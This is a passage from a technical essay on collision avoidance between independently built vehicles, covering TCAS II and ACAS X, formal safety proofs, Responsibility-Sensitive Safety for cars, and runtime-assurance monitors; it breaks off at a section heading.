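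This arrangement depends on the other aircraft's equipment, because TCAS II can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Maggard's FAA slides, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), describe the head-on collision of a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet over Brazil in 2006. Neither crew received a warning because the Embraer's transponder and TCAS weren't operating, which its pilots hadn't noticed.

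### One published logic for every maker

The standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the standard together with regulators, manufacturers, pilots' unions and airlines. It includes the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS II and as working code for its successor, ACAS X. According to EUROCAE (2023), makers of ACAS X can choose their programming language and hardware as long as the algorithms produce the intended output. Makers can compete on price, weight or displays, but they can't change when the system tells a pilot to climb.

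A regulator then turns the standard into an approval order for the equipment. The maker shows that its unit complies, and a further approval covers installation on a particular type of aircraft. When TCAS II was new, Bendix-King and Honeywell each built units to the draft standard. Both makers' units received limited certificates after flight and ground tests, then flew more than 4,500 hours with United and Northwest Airlines.

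Aircraft with old and new versions of TCAS II still encounter each other. American rules accept a substitute for TCAS II only if it can coordinate with units as old as version 6.04A Enhanced. Version 7.0 added the ability to reverse an advisory if the situation changes during an encounter between two equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower address can reverse the advisory and signal the other, which complies even if its own software is older. With three versions in service, there are only six pairings of logic to examine, however many companies build the units.

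### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Testers estimate how well the logic works by simulating encounters drawn from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. The models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Analysts picked out the encounters and measured how speed, altitude, turns and climbs are related. Higher aircraft, for example, tend to fly faster. To generate an encounter, the model samples a starting situation and then the changes that follow at each step.

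Each simulated encounter runs twice, once with the system and once without. Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, by the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite. The risk ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

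Suppose testers draw a million encounters, and 2,000 of them end in a near collision without TCAS II. With it, 100 of those still do. In another 25 encounters, which would have been harmless, an advisory causes a near collision by moving one aircraft into the other's path. The risk ratio is $125/2{,}000$, or about 0.06. The 25 new near collisions matter because the equipment itself causes them. The FAA acknowledges that TCAS II causes some near collisions, but puts the total at less than a tenth of what it would be without the system.

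A million encounters are enough here because they include plenty of near collisions. With 125 near collisions, the margin of error is about 18% either way. If near collisions are much rarer, testers can sample dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

The ratio is only as accurate as the model, so engineers also test encounters with real aircraft. The team that developed the airliner version of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check the simulations. It then flew the system in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months, which led to further changes in the alerts and the tracking software.

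### Mixed equipment and pilots who don't respond

Katz and colleagues report that TCAS II cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. These figures can be used to estimate the risk ratio for mixed traffic, for example if 90% of aircraft have the system and aircraft meet at random.

| Aircraft with TCAS II | Share of encounters | Remaining risk in such an encounter | Contribution to the risk ratio |
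|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 1/62 | 0.013 |
| One | 18% | 1/8 | 0.023 |
| Neither | 1% | 1 | 0.010 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.046 |

The 1% of encounters with no protection account for more than a fifth of the remaining risk. Real traffic doesn't mix at random. Aircraft without TCAS II are mostly small and fly in different places from equipped aircraft, so encounter models treat them separately.

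The same table can be used to roughly estimate the risk when crews ignore their advisories. If every aircraft has TCAS II but one crew in ten doesn't respond, counting those crews' aircraft as unequipped gives a risk ratio of 0.046 again, nearly three times the ratio with full compliance. The true ratio could be higher, because some crews do the opposite of what they're advised to do, while the other aircraft's safety depends on them following the advisory.

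### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS II, and the two units had coordinated opposite advisories, with the Tupolev's crew advised to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. But an air traffic controller, who was working alone and couldn't see the advisories, had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

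The two collision avoidance units would have passed any test that ended when they issued their advisories. But two crews and a controller were also making decisions, and only the units were exchanging messages about which way each aircraft should go. The controller worked out his own solution from older information, and it happened to be the opposite of theirs.

Version 7.0 could in principle have reversed the advisories, sending the Boeing up while the Tupolev went down. But according to the FAA, its reversal logic had a weakness when two aircraft were close in height and moving in the same vertical direction, with only one crew following its advisory. A near collision in Japan in 2001 had also involved a crew that manoeuvred against its advisory. According to an MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) report, a repair was proposed in 2004, and the laboratory and an FAA test centre used simulations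 designed to push the logic to its limits. The repair became part of version 7.1, which recognises this situation and allows additional reversals.

Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old instruction by climbing or descending faster, when the correct response was always to reduce vertical speed.

Procedures now specify what to do when a resolution advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, as happened in the fatal Überlingen collision. Pilots must give the advisory priority, and controllers must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they learn that it is responding to an advisory. The second rule still depends on the crew telling the controller in time.

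The software fix took years to reach the fleet. RTCA approved version 7.1 in 2008, and Europe required it on all airliners covered by its rules from 2015, according to FAA slides. A robotaxi company can fix the software in its own cars overnight, but aviation's slower process gave every maker the same fix and let researchers test it with the older versions it would encounter.

### ACAS X

TCAS II consists of many interacting if-then rules, so a small change to one can affect the rest unpredictably. It also produces many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. ACAS X, the FAA's replacement, uses a large table computed in advance instead of the rules. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for every possible advisory, and the unit picks the advisory with the lowest.

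The vertical version describes a situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer apart horizontally. The computation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. If $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in situation $s$, the total expected cost is

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

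where $s'$ runs over the situations that may follow. The immediate cost is high for a collision and lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

For example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If the risk of collision is 3% without an advisory and 0.5% with a climb advisory, the expected penalty is 30 points for staying silent and 15 for advising a climb, so the table favours a climb. If the risks are 1% and 0.2%, the expected penalties are 10 and 12 points, so the unit stays silent. The developers had to decide how many unnecessary alerts a reduction in risk is worth, which took 15 months of adjusting and retesting. In FAA studies, the resulting system was 20% safer than TCAS II and issued 65% fewer alerts.

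The ACAS X table assumes that the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random rather than reacting. This works because ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS II. When it receives "do not climb", it heavily penalizes every advisory to climb. It therefore doesn't need to predict the other unit's policy and relies only on that unit complying with the message. The same approach makes ACAS X compatible with TCAS II, whose logic is entirely different.

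Encounters with several aircraft are harder. ACAS X calculates the value of each advisory against each intruder separately, then picks the advisory with the best worst-case value. In an example from Katz and colleagues, two intruders are equally far away on opposite sides. Turning either way could be equally bad, so the system recommends no manoeuvre.

The variants for drones add turns, because many drones can't climb fast enough to rely on vertical escapes. According to FlightGlobal, one requirement for TCAS is a climb rate of 2,500 feet per minute. ACAS Xu is for larger uncrewed aircraft, ACAS sXu for small ones and ACAS Xr for helicopters. A simple rule of opposites doesn't work for turns, because two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while one overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When paths cross, it is less clear what one aircraft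 should tell the other. ACAS Xu needs a second optimised table to choose that message.

### What the proofs covered

Simulation samples encounters, while a proof covers every encounter that satisfies its assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, determined the positions and speeds from which ACAS X's advice is safe under precise assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which returns to this work, writes the theorem in the form

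$$(\textit{init} \land L) \rightarrow \big[\big((\textit{advisory};\,?L \,\cup\, \textit{skip});\ \textit{acc};\ \textit{motion}\big)^*\big]\ \textit{nocol}.$$

$L$ is the safe region for an advisory. The brackets contain a loop in which the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies $L$ or keeps the old one, the pilot accelerates, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that if the encounter starts inside $L$ and some basic conditions hold, the aircraft never collide, however many times the loop repeats.

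Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and one is told to climb while the other stays level. By the formula for a climb, the first aircraft needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so a climb advisory with 15 seconds left is inside the safe region and one with 8 seconds left is outside it. If the pilot reacts five seconds more slowly, the boundary moves to 15.6 seconds and neither advisory is safe. The proof covers all combinations of height and speed, but it depends on the same kind of assumption about the pilot.

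*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) then compares its safe regions with the advice from a real version of ACAS X that was still in development. It reports cases where the system gave advice that the theorem did not support. Such a conflict doesn't make a collision certain, because the basic theorem covers only whether one advisory is enough by itself, and a later advisory might still rescue the aircraft. In some situations in the last seconds, neither a climb nor a descent can help. But each conflict gave the developers a specific place in the table to examine, which random simulation might not have reached.

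### Approval and use in 2025 and 2026

RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the FAA's approval order for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020. By September 2023 no company had applied for approval, according to Maggard. One reason was that European rules still allowed only TCAS II version 7.1, and Boeing and Airbus wouldn't install a system that couldn't fly in Europe.

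A European Union (2025) regulation removed that obstacle by letting large aeroplanes carry either system. EASA, the European regulator, proposed the change in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024). The proposal made ACAS Xa voluntary and left out ACAS Xo, a variant for special operations, because nobody had yet assessed it in European airspace. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but makers can still produce existing ones.

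The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, wrote in its 2026 report on the Washington collision that no ACAS Xa system was in operation. The International Federation of Airworthiness claims in an undated article that ACAS Xa is already in use, but the NTSB's account is better documented. Europe's ATM Master Plan projected first use by the end of 2025 and full use by the end of 2035.

In January 2025, an airliner descending to land in Washington hit an Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac. The airliner's TCAS II gave a traffic alert but no instruction to climb, because it suppresses such instructions, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet during descent. That limit dates from when the system couldn't detect whether another aircraft was on the ground.

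### What carries over to cars, ships and drones

Two TCAS units only have to coordinate which aircraft goes up and which goes down, and they do this with a short message and a tie-break. Every unit uses published logic, and radar records show what kinds of encounter to expect. Each unit also broadcasts its resolution advisories with information about the intruder, so regulators can study individual encounters, which robotaxi crash statistics don't allow. Engineers can then reason about each unit separately, assuming the other follows the agreed rules.

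Flight itself also gives airliners an advantage, because they can pass above and below each other and never stop in the air to wait. The risk ratio therefore measures collisions but not deadlock, which a certifier of cars can't ignore.

Cars lack most of these conditions. No rule requires a Waymo and a Zoox to exchange a message about who will back up, and each company keeps its driving logic secret. Road traffic has been recorded extensively, but most of the drivers were human, and the companies hold much of the data. Even a mandatory message would have to contain more than a TCAS message does. In the one-lane example, a tie-break by serial number might require car B to reverse when the van behind is blocking it. The messages would need to include where each car can go as well as who should yield.

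Ships are somewhat closer to the aircraft case. International rules already require two motor vessels that meet head-on to turn to starboard, and large ships broadcast their positions, which leaves records for building encounter models. But the rules rely on mariners' judgement, especially when several vessels meet, and they don't specify any software. Two makers could follow them and still disagree about when a meeting counts as head-on.

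Drones could adopt the aviation method most directly, since ACAS Xu and sXu already have prescribed logic and a way to coordinate, but the European regulation of 2025 doesn't require uncrewed aircraft to carry either system. EASA has found only ACAS Xa to be equivalent to TCAS II in European airspace, so the drone variants would need their own assessment. There is also less recorded drone traffic to model. Katz and colleagues note that for new types of aircraft, modellers may have to rely on expert judgement, and a risk ratio calculated that way depends on guesses about traffic that doesn't exist yet.

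## Proofs that hold for any partner within stated assumptions

Rival driving systems don't run one published logic, as collision-avoidance units do. But an engineer can sometimes prove a car safe from a much weaker assumption, such as that no car ahead of it brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. Let $W$ be the set of all behaviours that respect such limits. The engineer then has to prove that

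$$\text{for every } w \in W,\ \text{the car never touches a partner that behaves like } w.$$

The word "every" includes policies that nobody has written yet, so a new competitor or software release needs no new proof as long as its behaviour stays within $W$. However, $W$ can't contain every behaviour. Abadi and Lamport (1994) point out in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system behaves as intended if its surroundings are hostile enough.

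### Contracts between separately built systems

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed. Computer scientists write it as $\langle A\rangle\, M\, \langle P\rangle$, where $M$ is the component, $A$ the assumption and $P$ the guaranteed property. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines the contract as true if every system that contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. For a car in traffic, $A$ could be that the car ahead never brakes harder than a given limit, and $P$ that the two cars never touch.

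The simplest rule for combining two components is

$$\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \ \text{ and } \ \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle.$$

The first maker proves that its component satisfies a property $P$ if an assumption $A$ about the second component holds. The second maker proves that its component satisfies $A$ whatever happens. Together the two components then satisfy $P$, even though neither maker has seen the other's code. This works for one car following another, because the front car's braking limit doesn't depend on the car behind.

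When two cars approach each other head-on, each car's contract assumes what the other's guarantees. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport explain that this is tricky because a component has to behave correctly only while its environment does, and each component is part of the other's environment. If both cars violate their guarantees at the same moment, each car's assumption is false, so neither has broken its contract.

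### Why mutual reliance works for collisions but not for progress

Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, close this loophole by requiring a component to keep its promise for at least one step longer than its environment satisfies the assumption. On the one-lane street, both cars could sign this contract: "If the oncoming car has kept this rule so far, then in the next step I will move forward by at most 5 metres, and only if the gap is more than 10 metres."

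The proof goes one step at a time. At the start there is a gap between the cars, and neither car has broken the rule. Suppose both have kept the rule up to some step and a gap remains. By the contract, both keep it for one more step. If the gap is 10 metres or less, neither car moves forward. If it is more than 10 metres, they close it by at most 10. A gap remains in both cases, so the same argument applies to the next step and every step after it. The proof holds for any two policies that keep the rule, whatever their sensors or training.

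In the jam described at the beginning, cars A and B kept this rule at every step. The proof therefore covers their encounter, and its conclusion is correct, since they never touched. But the rule also allows two cars to stand 10 metres apart forever.

Suppose each car's contract also requires it to clear the street eventually if the other eventually gives way. If both wait forever, each one's assumption is false, so again neither has broken its contract. The step-by-step argument doesn't help here, because there is no step at which a car has waited too long to do something "eventually". *TaDA Live* (2019), which presents a method for proving that programs running side by side will finish, prevents this circular reasoning by arranging obligations in layers. A program may rely only on obligations in a lower layer than those it still has to fulfil.

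On the street, the lower layer could require the car nearer a kerbside gap to pull in without waiting for the other. The other car could then rely on that. But the two cars have to agree on which is nearer, they need a tie-break, and the gap has to be reachable.

Computer scientists differ on whether the absence of deadlock is a safety property or a liveness property. *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* (2023) classifies it as safety, which makes sense for programs where a checker can recognise a state that no participant can leave. Under either classification, the guarantee that each car eventually gets through is a liveness property and needs a separate proof.

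### Safe states against a worst-case partner

Worst-case reachability is a way to calculate where a car can keep its promise. A state is safe if, for every permitted action of the other car, this car has a response that leads to another safe state. The calculation starts with $S_0$, the set of all states without contact, and repeatedly removes the states from which the other car could force its way out of the set:

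$$S_{k+1} = \{\, s \in S_k : \text{for every permitted } w \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } f(s,a,w) \in S_k \,\}.$$

Here $a$ is this car's action, $w$ is the other's, and $f$ gives the next state. The states never removed are safe. This version lets the car see the other's move before it responds. If both move at once, the car needs a single action that works against every $w$, and fewer states are safe.

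In the one-lane example, whether the starting state is safe depends on the assumption about car A. Car B starts 10 metres from A, with 15 metres of room behind it. If A may advance 5 metres at every step, it can reach B within five steps however B responds, so the starting state isn't safe. If A may advance only when the gap is more than 10 metres, B is safe as soon as it stops.

*Who is Responsible?* (2024) describes a simulated road scene in which one of three cars can drive through safely whatever the other two do, while those two can avoid a collision only by cooperating. An assessor could approve the first car's manoeuvre without knowing anything about the other cars' policies, but those two would need a contract requiring them to cooperate.

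A standard way to do the calculation is to store an answer for every point on a grid, which leads to the same state explosion as in model checking. With 100 values per variable, the gap between two cars in one lane and their two speeds require a million points, and adding each car's sideways position and heading brings the total to 100 trillion. Engineers therefore look for situations simple enough that a formula gives the worst case.

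### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formulas of this kind for cars come from Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, take right of way only when others give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

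For each driving situation, RSS turns these rules into a condition that a car can check from present positions and speeds, and a "proper response" for when the condition fails. For one car behind another, the condition is that the gap must be larger than

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or larger than zero if $d$ is negative. The rear car drives at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes up to $\rho$ seconds to respond, may accelerate by up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$.

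With both cars at 20 metres per second, $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore about 43 metres, close to the 40 metres given by the two-second rule. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Required gap (m) |
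|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | 63 |
| Rear car is sure to brake at 6 m/s² | 24 |

The proof considers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time. Because $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both. The proof then uses induction over time. No crash can happen while the gap is safe, and whenever it becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a crash until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

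On roads where all the lanes run in parallel, an RSS car can calculate its response to each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest limit. This works because no rule requires a front car to speed up for a car approaching from behind. If one did, a car might have to accelerate for the one behind it and brake for the one in front at the same time.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, presents RSS as an assume-guarantee contract. The proof that a car is safe assumes that the others follow the five rules, and a second argument shows that the car's own response follows them too, so the others can rely on it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box. Waymo and Zoox could therefore both accept the contract without revealing how their software works.

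### When one car doesn't comply

If every car on such a road responds properly, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". If one car doesn't comply, they guarantee only that a compliant car won't cause a crash. It could still be hit, because a car surrounded by others can't escape if they close in, and it could avoid all such positions only by staying off the road.

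Even a small departure from the assumptions can cause a crash. Suppose the rear car in the earlier example keeps its 43 metres, but the front car has better brakes than assumed and slows at 10 m/s². The front car stops after 20 metres instead of 25, so in the worst case the rear car needs 5 more metres to stop than it has. It hits the stationary car at $\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 5} \approx 6.3$ metres per second, or about 23 km/h. A rear car that could brake a little harder than its guaranteed 4 m/s² would avoid the crash, but that extra braking isn't part of the proof.

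The fifth rule gives some protection against cars that misbehave. When another car has failed to respond properly, a compliant car must take evasive action if it can find a manoeuvre that doesn't break its duties to anyone else. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, this can mean crossing lane markings. To look for such a manoeuvre, the car assumes that the other will keep its current acceleration, or stop if it is slowing down. Because this assumption covers only one behaviour, the manoeuvre isn't guaranteed to be safe against every behaviour in $W$.

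RSS also has a formula for oncoming cars. With the same acceleration and response time, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², two cars approaching at 5 metres per second each need about 16 metres between them. If they get closer, both must brake to a stop. Once stationary, they need only about 1.3 metres, so they could creep forward until the gap shrinks to that distance. The rule then forbids both cars from moving forward but doesn't require either to back up, so two cars that follow it perfectly can block a narrow street permanently.

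Fault under RSS also doesn't always show who helped and who did harm. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that a car could be at fault under RSS for departing from its proper response even when the departure benefits others. An assessor who counts rule violations will therefore also need to look at outcomes.

### Real roads and real brakes

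Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the RSS following-distance formula can miss a collision in the middle of braking. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, and the rear car is sure to brake at 8 m/s² while the front car can brake at most at 4 m/s². The formula gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well before the front car does. Yet during its half-second response time and the start of its braking, the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on the front car, so they collide if the gap is smaller than that. Intel funded the study, employed Weast and was testing RSS with Mobileye.

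The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder, so it does not cover this case. But an engineer who copied the formula without that condition could get a wrong answer. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case.

They were more concerned with how much the distance depends on the road. They calculated the required gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under different braking limits, measured in multiples of gravity (g). The gap is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car brakes at no more than 1 g. If ice under the rear car reduces its guaranteed braking to 0.05 g, the gap grows to 695 metres. A car that kept the same distance in all conditions would have to use the largest one, and few people would accept a gap that long on a dry road.

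Other assumptions can fail no matter how large the gap is. A lead vehicle can hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes allow, or slide backwards down an icy hill. Even on an ordinary road, new tyres or low tyre pressure can change how hard a car brakes, and the car behind can't detect this.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that a high value for the front car's braking covers more real cases but makes driving very defensive, and argued that regulators should set the values. Defensive driving requires longer gaps, which reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and drive at 20 metres per second, a gap of 43 metres allows about 1,500 cars an hour in one lane. Assuming that the car ahead can stop instantly reduces this to fewer than 1,000.

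Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and proving a safe distance for each. The car then chooses the region it appears to be in. This lets it drive closer to other vehicles on dry roads, and the proof within each region remains exact. But someone still has to estimate, from statistical evidence, how often the car picks the wrong region.

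Perception errors cause the same kind of difficulty. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is actually 18, the required gap is 48 metres instead of 43. A mistake about direction is worse, because at 5 metres per second RSS requires about 6.6 metres behind a car going the same way but 16 metres from an oncoming one. A car that mistook an oncoming vehicle's front for its back, as one commenter guessed the Waymo did in Austin, could follow RSS correctly and still use the wrong formula.

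Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing to make such errors rare. If two independent subsystems each fail in one hour out of 32,000, they fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But glare or fog can affect both. If one in a hundred of a subsystem's failures coincides with a failure of the other, both fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, roughly 300 times as often.

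### From a rule to a whole car

Proving that a driving rule prevents collisions doesn't prove that a car will follow it. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) divides the safety claim into a provable lemma that following the rules prevents collisions and an assumption, possibly false, that the vehicles follow them. It extends the lemma to intersections.

Even the following-distance rule takes a lot of work to prove. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof done with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the reasoning. A computer could in principle finish this kind of proof by itself, because there is a general procedure for statements about real-number arithmetic. But the calculation would have taken too long, so the researchers had to divide it into smaller cases.

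Hasuo sees two obstacles to proving a whole car safe. Its controller contains learned and numerical components that are hard to analyse, and the rules must cover every moment of every journey, which involves an enormous number of driving situations. He argues that a correct rule stays correct, so engineers can keep adding rules for decades. They can also give existing rules more ways to respond. For example, a car that may swerve as well as brake can follow the car ahead more closely. In the meantime, a simple monitor can enforce the existing rules, whatever the controller does.

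Control barrier functions are another way to get a guarantee without analysing a learned policy. The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, such as the actual gap minus the required one. The car may choose only commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 0.5 metres per second. The margin can keep shrinking but never drops below zero. A filter can take each command from the learned policy and change it only as much as the inequality requires. The guarantee holds if there is always a command that satisfies the inequality for every permitted action of the other car. The engineer still needs a set $W$ to ensure that such a command always exists.

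The 2025 work on causal responsibility suggests using its measure to train barrier functions that account for who is restricting whom. A trained function would need its own proof that it satisfies the inequality. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) argues that formulas alone don't provide a criterion that adapts to the interaction, and describes a learned safety score kept within bounds around a physical formula. Such a score can help a car choose between collision-free paths, but it doesn't prove that any of them is safe against every permitted partner.

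### Robots that share the correction

Robots that move in open space often use reciprocal collision avoidance, in which each robot makes half of the necessary change. Let $u$ be the smallest change in the relative velocity of robots 1 and 2 that would avoid a collision within a chosen time, and let $n$ be a unit vector in the direction of $u$. Robot 1 then chooses a new velocity $v_1'$ such that

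$$\left(v_1' - \left(v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u\right)\right)\cdot n \ge 0,$$

and robot 2 does the same in the opposite direction. Adding the two conditions shows that the relative velocity changes by at least $u$ in the direction of $n$. The robots don't have to exchange a message, but both must calculate the same $u$ and follow the same rule.

For example, two delivery robots approaching head-on will meet in four seconds and must pass with their centres 2 metres apart sideways. They need a relative sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, so each moves aside at 0.25 metres per second.

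If the second robot uses a different rule and drives straight on, the first gains only 1 metre, and they collide. If the first robot instead recalculates every second, each time making half of the change still needed, its sideways speed rises from 0.25 to 0.67 metres per second and it gains 1.875 metres in total, which is still 12.5 centimetres too little. Recalculating more often reduces the shortfall, but the original proof no longer applies.

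A partner that also moves aside can be worse than one that does nothing. If two robots are approaching head-on and one swerves to its right while the other swerves to its left, they both move towards the same side of the pavement and their corrections cancel out. TCAS units prevent this by transmitting to each other which direction to avoid. Having each robot make the full correction every time is also unreliable, because together they get twice the separation they need, and each may then steer back, which recreates the problem.

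The proof also requires enough room. In a crowd, a robot may have no velocity that satisfies the conditions from all its neighbours. On a one-lane street, two cars can't move aside for each other, so both may stop.

### Intersections with human drivers

Proofs for mixed traffic have to cover human drivers, who won't follow a complicated protocol. *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Hsieh and Kumar, 2018) proposes an intersection where people follow ordinary traffic lights and autonomous cars request permission by radio. In the model, human drivers can change speed at any time, and they may respond more slowly and brake less hard than autonomous cars. Autonomous cars can change speed only at fixed intervals and must leave enough room for a human driver behind them to stop.

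Roadside sensors track the human-driven cars, and the light stays amber until every one of them has either passed or can still stop. The distance that a human driver needs is

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2b} + v_{\max}T + s_{\min},$$

where $b$ is the braking limit, $T$ the response time and $s_{\min}$ a fixed margin. At 15 metres per second, which is also the speed limit $v_{\max}$ in this example, with braking of 5 m/s², a response time of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 2 metres, this comes to 47 metres.

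The proof covers autonomous cars from any maker, provided they follow the protocol. It also depends on human drivers stopping at red lights and sensors detecting every car. Equipment at the intersection sets the order in which cars cross, so the cars don't have to negotiate, but a city would have to install that equipment at every intersection where it wants the guarantee.

### Writing the assumptions down

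Two manufacturers can both have valid proofs that rest on incompatible assumptions. Rueß and Burton (2022) warn in *Safe AI* that automated vehicles from different manufacturers, following unharmonised norms, may form temporary systems that no single manufacturer has much control over. Manufacturers therefore need to share their assumptions about other vehicles with each other.

Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846, published in 2022, among the standards for which people have proposed using RSS. For common driving situations, it provides a common list of the kinds of behaviour that a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard a car ahead may brake, how quickly a neighbouring car may move sideways and how long another road user may take to respond. It doesn't fix the numbers, so two developers can both comply and use different limits.

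For the following-distance example, part of a record might look like this:

| Quantity | Assumed limit | A case outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of the car ahead | at most 8 m/s² | upgraded brakes |
| Direction of the car ahead | never backwards | sliding on an icy hill |
| Own response time | at most 0.5 s | overloaded computer |
| Own braking | at least 4 m/s² | worn tyres on a wet road |

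With such records, an assessor could find some failures without running a simulation. If one maker assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² and another sells a car that brakes at 10, the assessor can find the 5-metre shortfall by comparing the two documents. If all makers accepted the same limits, each system would need one check, as in aviation. A software update would then need one new check, as long as the limits stayed the same.

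Those checks would cover only the behaviour that the records describe. A limit on braking can help prevent a rear-end collision, but it doesn't determine which of two cars meeting on a one-lane street will back up. An assessor could ask makers to record that as well, for example as a promise that the car will reverse to the nearest gap within 30 seconds if the road behind is clear. That promise would not have applied in the Austin jam, because the Zoox had a parked vehicle behind it.

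## Monitoring and intervention during operation

A safety proof holds only while its assumptions are true, and a car can check some of those assumptions as it drives. Runtime assurance builds on this by monitoring the system in operation and overriding it when the monitor predicts danger. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor and the override instead of everything the system might do.

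### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system during normal operation, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when necessary. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the design to a 1998 conference paper on upgrading control systems safely.

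ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the idea into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. The unverified part is called the "complex function", and might be a neural network or a bought-in autopilot. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor checks for unsafe behaviour, and a switch gives control to either the complex function or a recovery function that keeps the aircraft safe. In one of ASTM's examples, the complex function is the human pilot of an F-16 fighter, which has a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and then returns control to the pilot.

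In a car, the recovery function might just brake. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It travels 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, so the monitor has to switch to braking while a stationary obstacle is at least 17.5 metres away. An engineer might set the threshold at 20 metres to leave a margin. A threshold of 40 metres would leave a larger margin, but the car would brake for many obstacles that its normal software would have steered around.

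The design works only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM writes this coverage as

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{recovery}}$$

and requires the developer to keep the system inside it. If fog prevents the car from detecting an obstacle until it is 15 metres away, 10 metres per second is outside the coverage. The car must slow to about 9 metres per second or stay off the road.

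### What still needs certification

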